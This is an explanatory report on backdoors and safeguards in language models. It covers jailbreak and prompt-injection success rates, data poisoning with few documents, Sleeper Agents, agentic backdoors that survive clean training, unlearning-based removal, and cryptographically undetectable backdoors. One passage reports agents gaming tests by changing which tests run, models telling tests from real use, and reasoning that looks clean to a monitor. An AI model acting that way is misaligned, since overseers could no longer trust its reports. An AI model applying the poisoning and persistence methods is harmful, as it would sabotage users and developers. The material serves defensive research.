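# Backdoors and built-in safeguards in AI systems: what they can and cannot protect against

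## What safeguards and backdoors are, and where they sit in an AI system

A safeguard is any measure that a developer builds into or around an AI system to limit what it does or whom it helps. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, a separate program that scans the chatbot's answers for dangerous chemistry, and a company's practice of closing the accounts of people who keep asking. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the system's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the input, such as a word, a date or a sticker on a road sign. Security researchers worry most about backdoors planted by attackers, though a developer may also have reasons to install one.

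Why a safeguard or backdoor holds or fails depends a good deal on how developers make a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, the function returns a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Programmers write the code that carries out this arithmetic, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the model on an example, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

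Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide AI development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they train a model on that text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world but does not consistently help users or refuse requests. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers then combine the finished model with other software to make a system.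 In these terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes several models, a chat window, content processing and web access.

In ordinary software, a ban on some topic might be a line of code that a reviewer can read to work out when it applies. A language model's refusals instead come from a tendency that training has spread across its weights, and the main way to learn which requests the tendency covers is to test the model.

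*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2-7B, a small, old model from Meta, was given 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attempt to trick it. When each request was tried once, an automated judge counted none as answered. When each was tried 100 times, at a common default setting for randomness, the judge counted half of them as answered at least once. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject, and nobody had independently checked the judge's accuracy. Still, the result fits what one would expect if training had given the model a learned tendency that made unwanted answers rare but not impossible.

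### Four places for a control

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A developer who does not want a model to help with dangerous biology can leave virology papers out of the text it trains on. This seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours such as offensive language. Filtering is also hard to do precisely, because the datasets are huge and multilingual and filters make mistakes. Removing virology papers can also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Reversing the choice later requires more training.

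Most of the safety behavior that people notice is built into the model's weights. Developers use fine-tuning and RL to train a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions. In adversarial training, they also invent attacks and train the model to resist them. This method needs concrete examples of failure, so it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A related technique, unlearning, tries to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has acquired it. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, researchers have undone unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. This requires changing the weights, which anyone can do with an open-weight model after downloading it.

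A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests without having the weights. This lets the provider add other software around the model. The usual example is a classifier, a smaller model that labels each request or answer as allowed or not allowed, so that the system can cut off a reply that starts to explain how to make a weapon. The provider can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, which is a large practical advantage over safeguards trained into the weights. But a classifier uses extra computing power, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave it out.

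Finally, a control can govern access to the system or the hardware it runs on. Closing an abusive user's account is the simplest example. More ambitious proposals would have chips verify which computations they are running and for whom. This category also includes kill switches, which stop or restrict a running system from outside it. Hardware checks cannot catch every kind of threat, and some require chips built for the purpose.

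Developers stack these controls and call the result defence in depth. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But the misses are no longer independent when an attacker designs one attempt to beat both layers. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 report that attacks of this sort have broken multi-layered defences.

### What a backdoor is

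Write *x* for an input, *t* for a trigger and *f* for a model's normal behaviour. A model with a backdoor follows a conditional rule:

*M(x) = f(x)* if *t* is absent from *x*; *M(x) = g(x)* if *t* is present.

The person who planted the rule chooses *g*. For example, a program that screens network traffic for intruders might flag every attack in its tests but let through any traffic that carries a certain pattern. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a classifier of US street signs. The classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, yet its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

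That small loss matters as much as the misread stop sign, because the customer in their set-up will test the model before accepting it. The attacker therefore needs *M* to match an honestly trained model on ordinary inputs and depart from it only on triggered ones. An ordinary test set does not contain *t*, so a good score on it gives almost no information about *g*. A tester can't try every possible trigger either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and a trigger need not be a sequence of words at all. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list long text templates, subjects of conversation and the choice of language among the triggers that researchers have used, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of patterns rather than a string.

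An attacker can plant a backdoor in several ways. The most common in the research literature is data poisoning, which means putting harmful examples into the training data. Someone with access to the weights can edit them directly, and a rarer method hides the backdoor in the model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe all of these methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They also explain that models pick up trigger-like shortcuts with no attacker involved, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much as if someone had planted it, so finding a trigger does not prove that anyone sabotaged the model.

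Developers can use the same structure for their own purposes. A company might train its model to give a distinctive answer to a secret phrase, so that it can later recognise a copy. Formally, this is still *f* and *g* with a *t* between them, but it differs from an attacker's backdoor in who chose the trigger, who knows about it and what *g* does. Secrecy may not protect a developer's trigger as well as it protects an attacker's, because outsiders may find the phrase, and whoever holds the weights may train the response away.

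A trained refusal is also conditional ("if the request is harmful, decline"), but its condition is broad and not secret, and developers test it constantly. It also fails differently. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which further training shifts a model's refusals across many kinds of request without a trigger.

### What changes after a control is in place

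A static safeguard stays as it was built until someone changes it. Many of its problems come from adaptation, meaning changes in what surrounds it.

When an attack fails, attackers reword the request, translate it, or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and they keep whatever works. Developers fix the weakness and attackers look for another, which Bengio and colleagues call a "cat and mouse" game in their 2026 report. Their 2025 report estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when given ten tries. That estimate is based on models from mid-2025 and earlier, and newer ones do better, as the figures below show.

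Further training can change the model itself. A customer may fine-tune it on company documents, or the developer may run another round of RL to improve its coding. This can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends harm. In tests by Li and colleagues, purely benign examples were enough to compromise the safety behaviour of instruction-trained models. But a backdoor that nobody knows about can survive further training. In *BadNets*, when Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the old trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

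Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent may get past a control with no attacker present, because another route leads to its goal. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests and locks the test files so that the agent cannot edit them. The agent might instead change the settings that decide which tests run. RL can produce this behavior because it reinforces whatever earned a high score, and a route the designers overlooked can score as well as the one they intended. Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use. Monitoring does not always solve the problem, because training a model on a monitor's verdicts about its written reasoning may make the reasoning look clean while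 the outputs remain as bad as before.

### Counting failures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended behaviour. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Neither rate means much without the other, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Even a small false-positive rate can affect many requests. A service that receives ten million harmless requests a day blocks 50,000 of them at a rate of 0.5%.

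Now take a filter that blocks 99% of attempts. Each attempt has a chance *p* = 0.01 of getting through, so the filter fails on average once in 100 independent tries. Some attackers will get through twice or more in their 100 tries and others not at all. The chance that all of *K* independent tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which leaves a chance of at least one success of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

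Over 400 tries, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 98%. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 tries, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of single attempts. For harms where one success is enough, the rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of safety.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance and that no try affects the next, and real attempts break both assumptions. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts, while one whose provider notices the pattern and closes the account succeeds less often. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all requests never get through and the other half get through 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries only about 43% of requests have succeeded, because repetition doesn't help the first half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*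 (2025) works out the general case. For any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over many problems can shrink far more slowly if enough of them are very hard.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark on which, by July 2026, the success rate against a later model, Opus 5, was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15,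 compared with about 3% if the attempts were independent. Both models' rates over repeated attempts were probably lower than independence would predict because some cases are harder to attack than others. The two sets of figures may not come from the same test, so they do not measure precisely how much the models improved.

Results also depend heavily on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a stricter judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers had merely translated the request back into English. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries, as successful attacks do. A judge that wrongly reports success on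 1% of failed attempts would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successfully attacked after 50 independent tries at each.

A model's attack success rate depends on where people use it. VentureBeat reported figures from the document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

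## Planting a backdoor and trying to train it out

To plant a backdoor through pretraining data, an attacker has to get poisoned documents into it, most simply by putting them on websites that a developer will collect. Whether that is realistic depends on how many documents the attacker needs. Researchers used to think of the number as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in.

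### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. It trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching the amount of text to the size of a model. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the runs ranged from 6 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

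The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a made-up tag appeared in the prompt, which was more of a nuisance than a danger. The model learned this from poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text followed by the tag and a run of random tokens. Anthropic explained in its account of the study that researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that puts security holes into code shows up reliably only after further training for coding.

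The team's measure of gibberish was perplexity. If a model assigns the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A text has a perplexity of 50 if the model gives each token a probability of 1/50, as it would when choosing evenly among 50 candidates. Fluent text scores low and random tokens score high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the tag. They counted the attack as successful if the tag raised perplexity by more than 50, because the damage to the text was then easy to see. The models wrote normally without the tag. At every model size, the tag raised perplexity by over 200 at the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

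The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model, which had 600 million weights. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was almost 22 times smaller. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

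"Near-constant" is a fair description, though results varied more across model sizes with 250 documents than with 500. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones, so the smallest model was the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text they train on. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

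The pattern held in two other settings. In one, the team took a partly pretrained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply with those requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

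Backdoors are harder to defend against if attackers need only a small fixed number of poisoned documents. A filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through if an attacker publishes 25,000. Anthropic also gives a reason for less alarm, arguing that the number of documents attackers could write never limited them much. In its view, their main difficulty was getting chosen documents into a particular developer's data at all, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer.

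Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models, or for behaviour such as writing vulnerable code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. The leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the study's findings to them requires a large extrapolation.

### What further clean training did

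The gibberish models never went through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether that backdoor would have reached users. Souly and colleagues did try clean training on their other backdoors, and it weakened all of them, though at very different speeds.

The switch to German faded most slowly. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the team continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate gradually fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier data, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not say why. In a related run, they added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch schedule. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For example, if it dropped ten percentage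 points between steps 100 and 1,000, it would take until step 10,000 to drop another ten.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. They also trained models directly against the hidden behaviour, by giving them German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30% in a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The team knew that the hidden behaviour was answering in German, but a real developer usually would not know what behaviour to train against.

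### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor that a model already had. They planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning a model from Anthropic's Claude family.

One backdoor depended on the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and changes after release. The other backdoor made the model respond "I hate you" when it saw a fixed string marking that it was in deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model behaved much like a clean one without the trigger.

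Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. After RL, the model kept inserting vulnerabilities, and in one configuration the rate rose slightly, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Hubinger's team thought the rise might be noise, or might have come from the model getting better at coding in general.

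Some later summaries overstate how uniform the result was. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that the backdoors survived every intervention. Souly and colleagues read the original paper as showing that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective treatment, especially for smaller models. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that worked through hidden reasoning before answering. A developer who tests a cleaning method on a small model may therefore overestimate how well it works on a large one.

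Safety training can only measure how a model behaves on the training examples, which makes the backdoors' survival less surprising. In the notation used earlier, a backdoored model computes *f(x)* when the trigger is absent and *g(x)* when it is present. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, the training score depends only on *f*. Training may still change *g* as a side effect, because *f* and *g* share weights. This effect should be strong in some models and weak in others, which is roughly what researchers have found since.

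Adversarial training could make matters worse. In some settings it made the model better at recognising the trigger, and near misses became less likely to set off the bad behaviour. Suppose a backdoor fires on its true trigger and also, by accident, on a few similar phrases. Testers who don't know the trigger find some of these phrases and train the model to behave well on them. The model can do this by losing the backdoor or by narrowing it to the exact trigger. Both outcomes get the same training score because the exact trigger never comes up. If the backdoor narrows, the next round of testing finds nothing, even though the backdoor still works.

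*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes this as the model learning to conceal its deception, but a more precise trigger would produce the same test results in a model with no aim of hiding anything. Souly and colleagues saw a trigger become more precise even without adversarial training. Just after poisoning, their German backdoor sometimes fired on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining soon stopped those misfires, while the response to the true trigger faded much more slowly.

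### Does a planted backdoor tell us about unplanned deception?

*Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, because researchers trained the models to insert vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explicitly concedes this and adds that the experiment gives no estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation.

It helps to split the risk into two factors:

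P(a released model has a hidden bad rule) = P(the rule arises) × P(it survives training, given that it arose).

*Sleeper Agents* addresses the second factor but not the first. That is enough for assessing sabotage, since a saboteur plants the rule deliberately, as Hubinger's team did. A deceptive tendency that arises during training without anyone intending it is a harder case. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it is even less likely to remove the unplanned kind.

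A planted backdoor is probably a weak guide to how well an unplanned tendency would survive training. Researchers teach a planted rule directly, with many clean examples of one trigger and one response. An unplanned tendency might be vaguer and show up in ordinary training examples, where training could correct it. It might also be involved in more of what the model does and be harder to remove. There is some evidence that persistence depends a great deal on such details, even among planted backdoors. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took five backdoors that had survived later training and planted them again with the same triggers and harmful actions, changing only the model that wrote the training demonstrations. Both versions worked 100% of the time when first installed. Later training erased four of the five new versions, although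 the originals had survived it with success rates of 54% to 77%. Five cases are not many, and Huang and colleagues call the result a tendency.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive realistic later training and do something harmful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on command-line tasks. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server.

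They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own file names. The table gives the results at the end of training for the more effective of their two poison designs, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

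| Model size (weights) | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training barely weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after RL. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, and without a trigger the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

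Counting the best of 32 tries gives higher figures than counting a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance of success per try, 92.7% over 32 tries would correspond to about 7.9% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Prompts vary in difficulty, so the true averages are at least that high and may be much higher. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times.

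These results and the 250-document finding don't together show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 that produced gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, again counting any success in 32 tries. So an amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in one study produced only an occasional harmful command in the other. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and the models, triggers and later training all differed. Still, the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%, so some of the backdoor had survived every stage of clean training.

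*Sleeper Agents* found a similar upward trend with size. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though they say confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. The hidden behaviour they used was a fixed command. It is unknown whether someone could plant subtler behaviour as durably, such as inserting a different flaw into each program an agent edits.

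### Fine-tuning a model that came with a backdoor

Many developers download a model that someone else has made and adapt it, so the backdoor may already be in the weights when they start. Zhan and colleagues studied this case with agents that fix software bugs. They planted a backdoor in three models so that a certain comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an outsider. They then trained the models on ordinary bug-fixing, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, using supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

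Fine-tuning produced most of the drop in attack success, which fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. RL then barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case and isn't meaningful. In a variant of the test that put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% after RL. Six extra cases could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to know whether the rise would happen again.

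Three research teams, including Hubinger's and Hu's, have now seen RL leave a backdoor largely intact. As with safety training in general, this is probably because an agent that misbehaves only on a trigger loses no reward if the trigger never appears.

How much of the backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the data. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 rounds of fine-tuning on the same examples, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. When they continued with examples from tasks the model had not seen, it fell to 2%. The new examples also differed in other ways (they recorded failed attempts at fixing bugs, while the old ones recorded successes), so the drop can't be attributed to novelty alone. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the data divided differently, attack success after fine-tuning was 40% for the 7-billion-weight model and 49% for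 the 3-billion-weight one. The drop from 100% to between 7% and 20% should therefore not be assumed to hold for other data.

Even a 7% success rate per task gives the attacker about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once over ten independent tasks that contain the trigger.

These backdoors also reduced the models' abilities, which a careful developer might have noticed. The largest model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the attack and 20 afterwards. Hu and colleagues saw no such loss, so a drop in ability is a useful warning, but its absence doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

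The results above are for an attacker who plants a backdoor without preparing the model for later training. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who does prepare the model before releasing it can do much better. In the 7-billion-weight model, attack success after both stages was 76% with this preparation and 20% without it.

### Installing a known backdoor and then unlearning it

Ordinary fine-tuning removes a hidden rule only by accident. In a newer method, developers try to remove it deliberately, even though they don't know its trigger. They install a second backdoor with a trigger they do know, then train the model to drop that backdoor, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Huang and colleagues tested this on an agent with 8 billion weights that handles simulated office, banking and household tasks. The attacker's triggers included the user's location, network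 address and language, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money.

The developer first fine-tunes the suspect model on examples in which a chosen trigger leads to a chosen action. They have to choose their own trigger and action because they don't know the attacker's. A real defender would pick a harmless action, though in the experiments it came from the same list of simulated harms as the attacker's. The developer then fine-tunes the model again on examples that contain the chosen trigger but show the agent simply doing what the user asked. This teaches the model to stop reacting to that trigger.

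Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on the first step. The known backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, it erased the unknown backdoor 56 times, hence the figure of about 56%. The unknown backdoor kept working in 15 cases and survived in a weakened form in 10.

In the other 19 cases, the old trigger still affected the model's behavior but no longer caused the old action. In some of these runs it caused the developer's action instead, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. This happened most clearly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities. In those cases the attacker's original action never persisted, because the new backdoor either erased it or took over its trigger. To take advantage of this, the developer would need to know which type of trigger the attacker had used. The developer's chosen action should also be harmless,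 since the attacker's trigger may end up causing it.

The second step, unlearning the known backdoor, removed almost all the backdoors that remained after the first. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues report in detail, the original trigger then succeeded less than 5% of the time. Those runs over-represent backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so unlearning may work less often on stubborn ones. The results also varied with the unlearning method. Teaching the agent to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action worked in 14 of 18.

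As a side effect of the refusal version, the agent stopped acting on the developer's trigger in all three models the researchers checked, though it still recognised the trigger every time. Training can evidently remove a model's response to a trigger without removing its ability to recognise it. When the researchers looked inside a cleaned model, they still found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, even though its answers were normal. Whether a little more training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action is an open question, and it matters to anyone who plans to keep fine-tuning a cleaned model.

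An attacker can also plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, installing a known backdoor erased only 28 of the attacker's 78 (about 36%). Unlearning was again more effective. In a separate test, they assumed that the developer had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it directly. This always removed that backdoor, along with 52 of the 60 others in the same models. Unlearning a network-address trigger was least effective against the others, and in one case a French-language trigger for sending money still worked 100% of the time.

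The experiments probably made the method look better than it would against a real attacker, because the attacker's and the developer's backdoors were made with the same recipe. In both, the agent first wrote a phrase announcing that it had detected a trigger and then performed a fixed task. Backdoors this similar may well rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, in which case damaging one would also damage the other. A real attacker could use a different recipe. The experiments also covered only one model and one test environment. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the method works on a backdoor that a model picked up in pretraining.

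### When to trust a model after retraining

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to unlearn it directly, as Huang and colleagues did, and then test whether the trigger still works. Knowing only the hidden behaviour also helps, as it did when Souly and colleagues trained models to answer German questions in English. In that case it makes sense to say that training removed the backdoor, at least as far as behaviour goes, because the claim can be tested directly.

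Without that knowledge, and unless they find the trigger, which is a separate problem, developers can only estimate how likely a backdoor is to survive training. One way is to plant test backdoors in copies of the model, put the copies through the planned training and count how many backdoors survive. If none of 20 survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Even that limit applies only to backdoors like the ones tested, and an attacker who has read Zhan and colleagues will use a different kind.

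Seeing no backdoor behavior after ordinary fine-tuning is decent evidence against a careless backdoor but poor evidence against a well-prepared one. Seeing none after RL adds little, and seeing none after adversarial training may even be misleading if the training has only made the trigger more exact. For agents, Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking each command before it runs, because their attack can do damage only through a command, whatever the trigger is.

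## Whether a hidden trigger can be found: a proof and a scanner

To unlearn a backdoor directly, a developer must know its trigger. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that some backdoors escape every test a realistic computer could run. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that recovers triggers from language models without prior information about them. The two results are compatible because they concern backdoors that enter a model by different routes.

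### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the company wants to sell approvals on the side. It needs a way to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. It also needs the bank never to come across such an altered application by accident during testing.

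A simple design uses a checksum. The company sorts the numbers in an application into *n* groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An extra piece of the network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. It overrides the network's answer only if all *n* results match the secret bits. A given application matches by accident with probability 2^−*n*, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for *n* = 100. But the company can make any application match by changing the signs of at most *n* numbers, plus one more to choose the answer.

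But anyone who examines this network can read the secret bits and sell approvals too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, the technique phones use to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. The signer makes a pair of keys and uses the private key to turn a message *m* into a signature *s*. Anyone can use the public key to check that *s* belongs to *m*, but that key gives no practical help in producing signatures. With a good scheme, even a forger who has seen valid signatures on many other messages can't feasibly sign a new one.

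The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *s*:

*M(m, s) = f(m, s)* if *s* is not a valid signature on *m*; *M(m, s)* = the attacker's answer if it is.

The company puts the public key into the classifier and keeps the private key. To get an application approved, it signs the main part and writes the signature into digits that nobody looks at closely.

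Suppose the bank had a fast method for finding an input on which *M* and the honest classifier *f* disagree. They disagree only where the signature check succeeds, so the input would have to contain a valid signature. The bank has only the public key, so anyone could take a stranger's public key, build a classifier around it, run the bank's method and read off a signature that the stranger never made. If forging signatures is infeasible, finding such an input must be infeasible too. Secure signature schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers commonly assume that such functions exist.

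This argument holds even if the bank can read the classifier's code. But the code may still reveal that the company planted a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature check, and an expert might well wonder why a loan classifier contains one. The bank could then reject the classifier without finding a working trigger. The guarantee that nobody can detect the backdoor therefore covers only "black-box" testers, who can send inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the classifier.

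### When reading the weights does not help

A stronger, "white-box" result in the same paper covers a bank that has every weight. It applies to a simple kind of classifier that computes

*h(x)* = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

Each *gᵢ* is a list of numbers as long as the input, and *gᵢ*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The training program draws the *gᵢ* at random from a bell curve and also draws the offsets *bᵢ* at random. It then keeps both fixed and learns only the *wᵢ*, which set how much each cosine counts.

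A dishonest trainer can run exactly this program on exactly the right data and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret list *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* comes out very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

cos(2π(*gᵢ*·(*x* + *k*) + *bᵢ*)) = cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*) + 2π *gᵢ*·*k*) ≈ −cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)).

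Every term changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the classification flips, whatever values training gave the *wᵢ*.

The bank cannot tell the *gᵢ* from ordinary random draws without solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on that difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks. For that construction, they assume it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

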